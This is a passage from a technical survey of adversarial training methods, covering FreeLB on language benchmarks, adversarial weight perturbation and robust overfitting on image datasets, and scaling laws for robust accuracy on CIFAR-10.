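Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both unprojected methods, PGD-K++ and FreeLB++. Accuracy under word-substitution attacks peaked later, at ten steps for PGD-K++ and thirty for FreeLB++. Li and colleagues suggest that a short attack explores too little of the embedding space, and that a very long one produces vectors that no longer resemble the original text. They may be right, but each extra step also allowed a larger perturbation, so these peaks don't show whether a better search would help if the maximum perturbation size were fixed.

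### FreeLB

Plain PGD training uses its $K$ attack passes only to find $\delta_K$. FreeLB ("free large-batch") also keeps the weight gradient from each pass, as free training does. For each batch, Zhu and colleagues proceed like this:

1. Draw a random $\delta_0$ and set a running total for the weight gradient to zero.
2. Run forward and backward once at $X+\delta_t$, starting with $t=0$.
3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to the running total.
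4. Use the embedding gradient to move from $\delta_t$ to $\delta_{t+1}$, and project.
5. After $K$ passes, update the weights once, using the total.

With learning rate $\tau$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)$$

This is the same update as from an ordinary batch $K$ times as large, containing $K$ perturbed copies of every text. In free training the weights change during the attack, so the perturbations lag behind them, while FreeLB keeps the weights fixed until the attack has finished.

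Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes a similar mismatch, because each attack step would be computed on a different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore switch off the same parts in all $K$ passes. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, FreeLB raised the score by 3.6 points with this fixed pattern and by 1.7 without it.

With three steps, FreeLB takes three passes per batch and plain PGD takes four, but both do about the same amount of arithmetic. For $K$ steps, plain PGD does the equivalent of about $2K+3$ forward runs and FreeLB about $3K$, because every FreeLB pass also computes the weight gradients. FreeLB therefore does slightly less arithmetic with two steps (6 against 7) and more with ten (30 against 23). In return, it learns from $K$ perturbed inputs instead of one.

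The sum in the update stops at $\delta_{K-1}$, so the model never trains on the final and strongest perturbation. With $K=2$, it trains on one randomly perturbed input and one input that has had a single attack step. Zhu and colleagues used $K=2$ for about half of their tasks and $K=3$ for the rest. In their experiments, FreeLB, though described as a multi-step method, therefore never trained on an input that had had more than two attack steps.

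### Results on language benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB mainly on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. The table gives scores on development data, and the FreeLB scores are medians of five runs. For the last three tasks, the ordinary score is the one RoBERTa's developers published.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Steps |
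|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 85.6 | 88.1 | 3 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 67.6 | 71.1 | 3 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 90.7 | 91.4 | 3 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 92.2 | 92.7 | 3 |
| SST-2 (is the film review positive?) | 96.6 | 96.8 | 2 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 92.2 | 92.6 | 2 |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 94.7 | 95.0 | 2 |
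| MNLI (implication, many genres) | 90.2 | 90.6 | 2 |

FreeLB also beat plain PGD and free training with the same step size and number of steps, but sometimes by very little. On QQP, FreeLB scored 92.60 and the other two about 92.5. In a separate comparison of individual models, FreeLB led plain PGD by 1.8 points on RTE and 0.6 on CoLA. The two tied on MRPC, half a point below ordinary fine-tuning.

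The large gains came on small datasets, where results are noisy. RTE scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points between runs. On GLUE's hidden test data, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8 with seven models combined for each task. RoBERTa's gain on CoLA shrank to 0.2 points on this test data.

Results on question answering were similar. FreeLB raised test accuracy from 64.4% to 65.4% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it gained 1.25 points on development data, but its test score was only 0.1 points above RoBERTa's published score.

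Zhu and colleagues also compared FreeLB with YOPO, a method that adds extra updates to the perturbation with little compute by backpropagating through only the first part of the network. They shortened YOPO's steps to keep the total movement the same. This comparison therefore tests search quality better than Li and colleagues' step counts do, though the extra updates are only approximate. YOPO scored lower than FreeLB on RTE, CoLA and MRPC, so finer steps over the same distance brought no benefit.

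### Regularization and robustness

All the benchmark scores above measure clean accuracy. They show that embedding perturbations work as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting accidents of its training data and so improves its performance on new, ordinary inputs. They provide little evidence about robustness. Zhu and colleagues say that they "turn our focus away from the security benefits" of adversarial training.

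In image models, adversarial training usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. PGD training lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. In text models, perturbing embeddings can raise clean accuracy without making the model more resistant to attacks on words. Altinisik and colleagues got their best clean accuracy with BERT from three-step PGD on embeddings. That model scored 93.8% on IMDB, compared with 93.5% for ordinary BERT, and 86.6% on MR, a smaller set of film reviews, compared with 85.3%. The same method did not improve average protection against word substitutions on IMDB. Training on actual substitutions improved average resistance but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

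FreeLB's results on attacked text are similar. *Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of adversarial texts for language-understanding models. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Advglue* lists scores of 50.2% for RoBERTa, 50.5% for FreeLB, and 53.7% for SMART, a related method that penalizes changes in the model's output under attack.

FreeLB made models more stable against small changes to the embeddings, though this is not the same as robustness to changes in the words. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000-step PGD to find the largest rise in loss near each text. They first checked that 100 random starts led to almost the same value, much as Mądry and colleagues had found for images. On MRPC, the median rise was 0.0102 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0057 after plain PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, however, the median after plain PGD training was about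 twenty times that after ordinary fine-tuning, and the values varied enormously from text to text.

The regularizing effect may not need an attack. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) replaces the gradient steps with random noise and trains the model to keep its output steady when the noise is added. The method matched or beat FreeLB and SMART on many tasks. It takes about four forward runs per batch, compared with nine for three FreeLB passes. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* raises the same doubt and finds that the benefits of adversarial training vary from task to task. One of FreeLB's two or three inputs is random noise, so some of its gain may come from that.

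Researchers still use FreeLB as a standard baseline defence. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs it with three steps and budgets of 0.15 to 0.6, following the original settings. Zhu and colleagues chose those settings to score well on clean-text benchmarks, so if FreeLB defends poorly with them, that is only weak evidence against multi-step training with settings chosen for robustness. Li and colleagues found that larger budgets generally improved resistance to word substitutions.

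### When extra steps should matter

A rough calculation shows where the multi-step view expects its advantage. Let $g$ be the gradient at the input and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. For a small change,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, FGM maximizes the middle term, which raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert$. If $\lambda$ is the strongest curvature in any direction, the last term can add or remove at most $\lambda\epsilon^2/2$. FGM therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most $\lambda\epsilon^2$, or $\lambda\epsilon/\lVert g\rVert$ as a share of the rise from the middle term. Doubling the budget quadruples the bound on the absolute shortfall, as does quadrupling the curvature.

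On this view, extra steps should help little at small budgets on smooth losses, and more as either the budget or the curvature increases. Mądry and colleagues themselves call FGSM a reasonable attack to train against at small budgets, where it finds nearly the same inputs as PGD. This agrees with the near-ties that Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported up to $6/255$ on CIFAR-10. The disagreement is over whether the loss stays smooth during training, since single-step training can make it more curved.

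For text, three steps should barely beat one at a tiny embedding budget such as 0.003, but clearly beat it at budgets large enough to cover the distance between words. The same should hold for large language models, some of which researchers train with ten attack steps. If single-step training matched PGD at large budgets too, given equal training time, that would be strong evidence against using several steps.

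## The case for perturbing the weights as well

Extra PGD steps give a better estimate of the worst loss around each training image, but they don't directly improve robustness on unseen images, where adversarially trained models are often much less robust. Supporters of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) argue that once the input attack is reasonably strong, an additional gradient computation is better used to perturb the weights than to strengthen the attack further.

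### Robust overfitting

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a small network, PreAct ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. By the end, it classified 84% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43% of attacked test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. In ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy is under 10 points.

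Most of the gap opened in the second half of training. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate, and then fell while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. This is called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it is a dominant problem in adversarial training, although ordinary deep networks suffer surprisingly little from overfitting. Their remedy was early stopping, or keeping the weights from an earlier epoch. It improved plain PGD training enough to match the best newer methods of the time.

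Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found robust overfitting with every learning-rate schedule they tried. In their runs, the loss on attacked test images climbed to about 4, whereas guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that robust overfitting was mild at an attack budget of $2/255$ and much worse at $8/255$.

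### The weight loss landscape

Write $\rho(\theta)$ for the average loss on attacked training images when the model has weights $\theta$. The weight loss landscape describes how $\rho$ changes as the weights move. Wu and colleagues plotted slices of it by moving a distance $s$ along a random direction $d$:

$$g(s) = \rho(\theta + s\,d)$$

They rescaled $d$ so that each filter (a small group of weights) moved in proportion to its size. The landscape is flat if $g$ barely rises as $s$ moves away from zero.

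Flatness could matter because the training and test losses have slightly different minima. Suppose the training loss is $50s^2$ at distance $s$ from one solution and $2s^2$ at distance $s$ from another, and each test loss has the same shape but its minimum is shifted by 0.2. Both solutions have zero training loss, but the test loss is 2 at the sharp solution and 0.08 at the flat one.

In Wu and colleagues' plots, the landscape stayed flat up to epoch 103 and then sharpened as the gap widened. The two also changed together on other networks and datasets, and under other learning-rate schedules. When a schedule kept the learning rate high for longer, the gap did not widen much until about epoch 175, and the landscape also sharpened late. This agreement in timing is better evidence of a link than a single comparison of finished models. Two earlier groups had looked for the link and missed it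 because they generated attack images once, on the original network, and reused them after moving the weights. Those images are too weak against the moved network, so the groups' plots underestimated its loss.

Wu and colleagues also found that early stopping, extra data and two modified losses all gave a smaller gap and a flatter landscape than plain PGD training, and the flatter the landscape, the smaller the gap. But a flat landscape helps only if the model has also learned to resist attacks on the training data. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape but not the best test robustness, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images when training stopped.

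Plots can mislead, so Stutz and colleagues measured flatness as the average rise in attacked loss when the weights move by a set fraction of their length. Across many training methods, flatter models were more robust. This relationship was stronger for random weight changes than for worst-case ones, even though AWP trains against worst-case changes. Their AWP-trained network looked flat in random directions but very sharp in worst-case ones. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) reports a related result, that training directly against PGD attacks on the weights did not make networks robust to such attacks. AWP may therefore work for a different reason from the one its objective suggests.

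Wei and colleagues offer another explanation of robust overfitting. Some classes share features, as cars and trucks share wheels. A wheel helps the network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the right answer is "car". Late in training, the network can lower its training loss further by dropping such features, but this reduces its test robustness. Wei and colleagues found that networks did rely less on shared features after their best epoch. Training on a teacher network's softened labels preserves these features and reduces robust overfitting without perturbing the weights.

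The two explanations may describe the same process. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), which also softens the labels, reports that its method flattened the landscape and that most remedies for robust overfitting do the same. Flatness could then be a side effect of whatever prevents overfitting. AWP is a more direct test, because it changes the training objective to favour flatness and leaves the labels and data alone.

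### How AWP works

AWP adds the rise in loss around the current weights to the training objective. The sum $\rho(\theta) + [\rho(\theta+v) - \rho(\theta)]$ simplifies to $\rho(\theta+v)$, so the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{v}\; \rho(\theta+v), \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert\theta_l\rVert \;\text{ for every layer } l$$

Here $v$ is the change to the weights, $v_l$ is the part of it in layer $l$, and $\gamma$ is the weight budget, typically 0.005 or 0.01. In its default form, AWP treats each batch as follows:

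1. Attack the images with PGD-10 at the current weights $\theta$, as in plain PGD training.
2. Run forward and backward once on the attacked images to get the gradient $g_l$ of the batch's average loss for each layer's weights, and set
$$v_l = \gamma\,\lVert\theta_l\rVert\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$
3. Move the weights to $\theta+v$ and compute the training gradient there, on the same attacked images.
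4. Remove $v$ and apply that gradient to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v)$$

For example, if a layer has two weights, $(3, 4)$, its weight vector has length 5. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the perturbation has length 0.025. If the gradient points along $(0.6, -0.8)$, the weights move temporarily to $(3.015, 3.98)$. If the training gradient at that point is $(0.7, -0.9)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, applying the update to the original weights $(3, 4)$ gives $(2.93, 4.09)$.

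The budget is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights means little. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. By rescaling one network, Stutz and colleagues changed its largest curvature, a measure of sharpness, from 1,990 to 505 or to 7,936 without affecting its robustness. A fixed budget would likewise be large for one version of the network and tiny for another.

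For a small $\gamma$, the loss that AWP minimizes is approximately

$$\rho(\theta+v) \approx \rho(\theta) + \gamma\sum_l \lVert\theta_l\rVert\,\lVert g_l\rVert$$

The training objective therefore penalizes weights where the loss is steep. Training can reduce this penalty by moving to a region where the same weight change raises the loss less.

PGD finds a separate change for each image. All images share the weights, so AWP searches for one change that raises the average loss of the whole batch, even if it lowers the loss on some images. AWP changes the weights after PGD has attacked the images, so those images are no longer quite the worst ones for the new weights. A stricter version of AWP would attack them again.

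### What the theory leaves unproved

Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits the error on new data for a network whose weights carry random noise. In its usual form, with $n$ training examples, Gaussian noise $u$ and a probability $q$ that the bound fails, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(\theta+u)] \le \rho(\theta) + \left(\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(\theta+u)] - \rho(\theta)\right) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2n/q)}{n}}$$

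In this formula, $R$ is the error rate on new attacked inputs, and $\rho$ now stands for the error rate on attacked training inputs instead of the loss. The KL term measures how far the noisy weights are from a distribution chosen before training. If the noise scales with the length of the weights, the last term is constant. Training can then change only the training error and the bracketed term, which is the average flatness. The average rise can't exceed the worst rise over the same set of weight changes, so reducing the worst rise, as AWP tries to do, also limits the average.

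The bound guarantees nothing here, because its last term is much larger than 1 and an error rate can't exceed 1. For a network with $D$ weights and noise $r$ times as long as the weights, the KL term equals $D/(2r^2)$. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the last term is about 42 even when the noise is as long as the weights ($r = 1$). With noise as small as AWP's budget, $r = 0.005$, it is about 8,400. The argument gives a reason to try flattening the landscape, but doesn't prove that AWP will reduce the gap.

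The reasoning also has gaps. The bound applies to networks with noise added to their weights, but developers use the network without noise. It assumes exact worst-case inputs and weight changes, which AWP only approximates. A related shortcut, which guarantees robustness from curvature alone, can fail. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) constructs a network at a global minimum of its training loss for which such a guarantee is wrong by a factor of more than 210.

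Flatness also depends on the attack used to measure it. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the single-step training loss can stay nearly flat along the path in weight space from a robust solution to one that has lost its robustness. A flat loss landscape under a weak attack is therefore little assurance of robustness.

### Results on images

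Wu and colleagues first tested AWP on the small ResNet, using three datasets and two kinds of budget, $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\ell_2$ with $\epsilon = 128/255$. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy under a PGD-20 attack, first for plain PGD training and then for PGD training with AWP. "Best" is the epoch with the highest robust accuracy and "last" is epoch 200.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
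|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 85.57% → 82.00% | 52.79% → 55.39% | 44.44% → 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 56.33% → 54.19% | 27.22% → 30.71% | 20.82% → 30.28% |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 92.18% → 93.85% | 53.36% → 59.12% | 44.49% → 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 89.57% → 90.18% | 69.15% → 72.69% | 65.93% → 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 62.65% → 65.07% | 41.33% → 45.60% | 35.27% → 44.66% |
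| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 93.69% → 95.95% | 66.87% → 72.57% | 65.03% → 67.73% |

AWP improved robust accuracy in every row, and on both CIFAR datasets it nearly eliminated the drop between the best and last epochs. On SVHN it cut the drop from 8.9 points to 3.3 under $\ell_\infty$, but under $\ell_2$ the drop grew from 1.8 points to 4.8. Clean accuracy rose in four rows and fell in two. The larger loss was 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, the most-studied setting.

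The last column overstates the benefit of AWP, because early stopping recovers most of that gain without it. In the first row, AWP gained 10.3 points over the final PGD-trained checkpoint but only 2.6 over the best one.

Results on WideResNet, a larger network, are more convincing because Wu and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack. They added AWP to five training methods. TRADES trains on clean images and penalizes any difference between the model's outputs on clean and attacked versions. MART emphasizes images the model misclassifies. The last two methods in the table use additional data. One pre-trains the network on it, and the other, RST, adds 500,000 images with labels predicted by another model.

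| Method | Clean accuracy, without → with AWP | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with AWP | Gain under AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.07% → 85.57% | 52.60% → 54.04% | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 53.08% → 56.17% | 3.09 |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 51.10% → 54.23% | 3.13 |
| Pre-training | 87.89% → 88.33% | 54.92% → 57.39% | 2.47 |
| RST | 89.69% → 88.25% | 59.53% → 60.05% | 0.52 |

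These gains are probably real, since results varied by less than 0.4 points between runs and AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Testing with AutoAttack was necessary because MART without AWP beat plain PGD training by 2.5 points under PGD-20 but trailed it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack.

RST, which already had by far the most robust network, gained the least from AWP. That fits the theory behind AWP, because more training data narrows the gap that AWP is meant to close. It also limits the case for AWP, which should help less where data is plentiful.

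### More steps, larger changes and random noise

One gradient step on the weights seems to be enough. Wu and colleagues tried one, five and ten steps within the same weight budget and got almost the same robust accuracy. They shortened the steps as they added more, so the comparison tests the quality of the search rather than the size of the change. Attacking the images again after moving the weights, then repeating the weight step, helped only a little. One such repeat increases the number of passes per batch from 12 to 23.

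The size of the weight perturbation, $\gamma$, matters much more. AWP clearly helped when $\gamma$ was between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02, the loss landscape was flattest and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images because the network had become too hard to train.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weights and saw almost no benefit at sizes up to $\gamma = 0.3$. The noise had to be as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss landscape as much as AWP did at $\gamma = 0.005$, and at that size it severely damaged training. Most of the difference is due to the number of dimensions. In a space of 11 million dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/3,300 of its length along the gradient, so to first order it barely changes the loss.

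Random noise can be the better choice for other purposes, such as training networks for low-power hardware that may corrupt stored weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise for this purpose with sharpness-aware minimization, which perturbs the weights adversarially during ordinary training on unaltered inputs. Sharpness-aware minimization was better against small corruptions but performed poorly against large ones.

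Wu and colleagues also compared AWP with common remedies for ordinary overfitting, including penalizing large weights, blending pairs of training images, and cutting patches out of images. None of these remedies beat early-stopped PGD training, as Rice and colleagues had also found, but AWP beat it by 2.6 points.

### What the extra pass costs

PGD-10 training takes eleven passes per batch, and AWP's weight step adds a twelfth. This 9% increase is close to the overhead of about 8% that Wu and colleagues report. The percentage is low because the input attack already takes ten of the eleven passes. The table's last column uses the earlier estimate that an attack step on the inputs takes as much compute as two forward runs, and a pass with weight gradients as much as three.

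| Training | Passes without AWP | Passes with AWP | Extra passes | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| PGD-3 | 4 | 5 | 25% | 33% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 12 | 9% | 13% |

A developer who trains with FGSM can add either a weight step or a second input step for the same number of passes. Wu and colleagues always used ten input steps, so their results don't show which is better in this case.

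Early stopping changes the comparison too. A PGD-10 run that stops at its best epoch, 103, uses 1,133 passes per training image, while AWP uses 2,400 if it runs for all 200 epochs. AWP could therefore need about twice the compute for its 2.6-point advantage over the early-stopped network, although a developer can't know the best epoch in advance and would have to train somewhat past it.

AWP also needs memory to restore the weights, either for a copy of $\theta$ or for the change $v$, each of which takes one number per weight. That is about 45 megabytes for ResNet-18 in 32-bit precision, which is negligible, but 14 gigabytes for a language model with 7 billion weights in 16-bit precision.

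### Perturbing the weights only for easy examples

AWP's weight step uses the average loss of the whole batch. To test which images it should use, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, grouped attacked images by their loss and based the weight change on one group at a time. Low-loss images alone were enough to stop robust overfitting, while using only high-loss images failed to stop it and made the network less robust.

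This makes sense if overfitting means memorizing the easy images. It also suggests that standard AWP perturbs the weights based mostly on the wrong images, because misclassified images usually have the largest gradients and so dominate the average.

Yu and colleagues' method, robust weight perturbation, takes up to ten weight steps. Each step counts only images whose loss is at most 1.7, meaning the model gives the right class a probability of at least 18%. The method stops early if no such images remain. On CIFAR-10 with the small ResNet, they report a best robust accuracy under PGD-20 of 52.32% for plain training, 55.54% for AWP and 58.55% for their method. Unlike in standard AWP, extra weight steps helped, up to about seven, probably because each step can push more images over the threshold.

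The advantage is smaller under C&W than under PGD-20, as the next table shows for a WideResNet. C&W maximizes a loss based on the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.52% | 55.47% | 54.51% |
| AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 55.78% |
| Robust weight perturbation | 86.86% | 62.87% | 56.62% |

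The new method beats AWP by 4.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.8 under C&W. The gain may be larger under PGD-20 because the threshold applies to the same loss that PGD-20 maximizes. But when Yu and colleagues combined the method with TRADES, the gain over AWP was larger under C&W (2.2 points) than under PGD-20 (1.3). The improvement is probably real but smaller than the headline figure.

Ten weight steps would bring the total to 21 passes per batch, as many as PGD-20 training. The search can end sooner when images are above the threshold, so the average number of passes should be lower, but Yu and colleagues report no timings.

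### Recent uses

Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, added AWP to single-step training, where the extra computation is relatively large. They trained classifiers of brain signals on users' own devices, and chose FGSM because those devices have little computing power. They averaged accuracy over several white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. Adding AWP to FGSM raised this average from 25.0% to 27.8% on a task with six imagined movements, and from 73.8% to 75.1% on a two-class task. Clean accuracy rose by more than a percentage point on both.

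The gain on the six-class task disappeared when Jia and colleagues removed the part of their system that normalizes each batch of signals separately. Without it, accuracy under attack was 20.3% with FGSM alone and 20.2% with FGSM and AWP together. AWP alone raised accuracy from 10.3% to only 14.0%, so it was also a poor substitute for attacking the inputs.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRACE, a method for fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with a low-rank form of AWP. GRACE freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA. The weight attack has a rank of at most 4, so for a 768-by-768 matrix it needs only about 1% as many numbers as a full perturbation. The rank is higher in layers where the loss has more curvature. GRACE also trains the model to keep its internal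 features similar under input and weight attacks.

On ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4/255$, GRACE reached 74.2% clean accuracy and 25.4% under a gradient attack taken from AutoAttack. PMG-AFT, the most robust of the earlier methods that Chopra and colleagues compared, reached 58.2% and 26.8%. GRACE gained 16 points of clean accuracy and lost only 1.4 points under attack. Some of that gain comes from training fewer weights, since PMG-AFT's clean accuracy rose to 70.0% when Chopra and colleagues combined it with a method that trains only a small set of added inputs.

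The ablation can't isolate the effect of perturbing the weights, because the weight-attack term also introduced PGD-attacked images. Adding that term, with ranks adapted to each layer, raised an average robustness score from 8.2 to 22.2. The score includes accuracy on unaltered photographs that are naturally hard to classify, so the original CLIP model scores 8.8 although it resists almost no attacks. Comparing ranks is more informative, because the input attack stayed the same. Raising the maximum rank of the weight attack from 2 to 8 increased ImageNet accuracy under attack from 23.1% to 26.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 74.3% to 73.7%.

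## The case for spending the compute on models, data and longer training

Supporters of single-step attacks, multi-step attacks and AWP mostly compare attacks while keeping the network and images fixed. A fourth view is that a developer with spare compute should add an attack step, train a larger network, generate more training images or train for longer, depending on which raises robust accuracy most.

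The best argument for this view is the history of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports 44% robust accuracy for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 and 71% for the best network of 2023. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps, and the later leaders typically used ten. Three more steps can hardly account for a gain of 27 points, so most of it must have come from larger networks, different losses and more images. AWP also added little to a network trained with plentiful extra data.

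### Where the compute goes

The attack uses most of the compute in these runs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, counts the arithmetic in one training iteration with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, in units of one forward pass. On the estimate used earlier, a backward pass takes one unit in an attack step and two in a weight update.

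| Part of the iteration | Forward runs |
|---|---|
| One run on the clean images, to get the outputs that the attack tries to change | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each a forward run and a backward run for the image gradient | 20 |
| Forward runs on the clean and the attacked images, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward run through both, with weight gradients | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Ordinary training takes three units of compute, so this iteration takes nine times as much. Keeping the clean outputs from the first row could save one unit. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used a cruder rule, multiplying ordinary training time by the number of steps, which gives a factor of ten. That project needed 53 machines working in parallel for PGD training on ImageNet.

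With $K$ steps the total is $2K+7$, of which the attack accounts for $2K+1$, or 78% of the compute at ten steps. Going from ten steps to one would cut the total from 27 to 9, and the developer could then use a network three times as large or train on three times as many images. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that TRADES takes 30% more compute than plain PGD with one step and 8% more with ten, while this count implies 80% and 17%. Their figures are lower partly because they count every backward run as two forward runs, even inside the attack.

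Across more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, Bartoldson and colleagues found that total training compute was within 1% of $7822\,ND$ floating-point operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images processed. The usual estimate for language models is $6ND$, with $D$ counting tokens. The constant is larger here because each iteration takes nine times as much compute, and because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average.

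### A law for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so training for longer and training on more data were the same thing. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. The loss on attacked test images followed

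$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

with $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$ and $E = 0.48$. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. The third term is a floor that neither can lower. A straight line then converts loss to robust accuracy, as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

The largest network trained had 366 million weights and processed 500 million images. With the best generator's FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives a predicted robust accuracy of 73.7%. The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. This is slightly better than predicted, because the formula describes accuracy under a PGD attack, which usually gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack.

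Most of the remaining loss is in the floor, the part that more compute cannot remove. Doubling the compute, split evenly between weights and images, would raise predicted accuracy by only 0.8 points. Replacing the generated images with perfect ones would raise it by 4.3 points at the same compute, and a developer who kept the old images would need roughly a hundred times the compute to gain as much. This evidence favors improving the data over adding more of it, at least for a run that is already very large.

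### Dividing the budget

Doubling $N$ costs as much as doubling $D$, so the best split is the one where a 1% increase in either lowers the loss equally. Setting those two gains equal gives

$$N^* \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.52}$$

where $C$ is total compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. Poor images change the advice. For the worst generator, with an FID of 35.5, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, or 5.4 times the weights and only 1.9 times the images.

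By this standard, the previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million weights that scored 70.69% under AutoAttack, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. Once trained, the smaller network also takes about a third as much compute to run. Their results also show that a developer can halve the network from its optimal size and add images to compensate, using only about 10% more training compute.

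This is good evidence that reallocating compute can raise robustness without changing the attack. However, the gain was under one point, and the larger increase to 73.71% took several times as much compute.

### The ceiling

With unlimited compute and perfect images, only $E$ remains, and predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%. With the generators available in 2024, it would level off at about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class processors. Their best network took about $10^{21}$ operations.

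Invalid test images may account for part of the ceiling. The team had three of its own members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like another class, such as a "horse" that most people would call a dog. Assuming people would correctly label all the attacked images that did not fool the network, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

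The 90.5% figure closely matches the fitted ceiling, but this could be partly luck. Only three people were tested, the attack had targeted the network rather than them, and the ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any training run. It is more certain that no method, including more attack steps, can recover all of the missing accuracy at $8/255$.

### A less hopeful estimate

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, using more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the network size, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. They then took the most robust network at each level of compute and fitted

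$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto C^{0.01}$$

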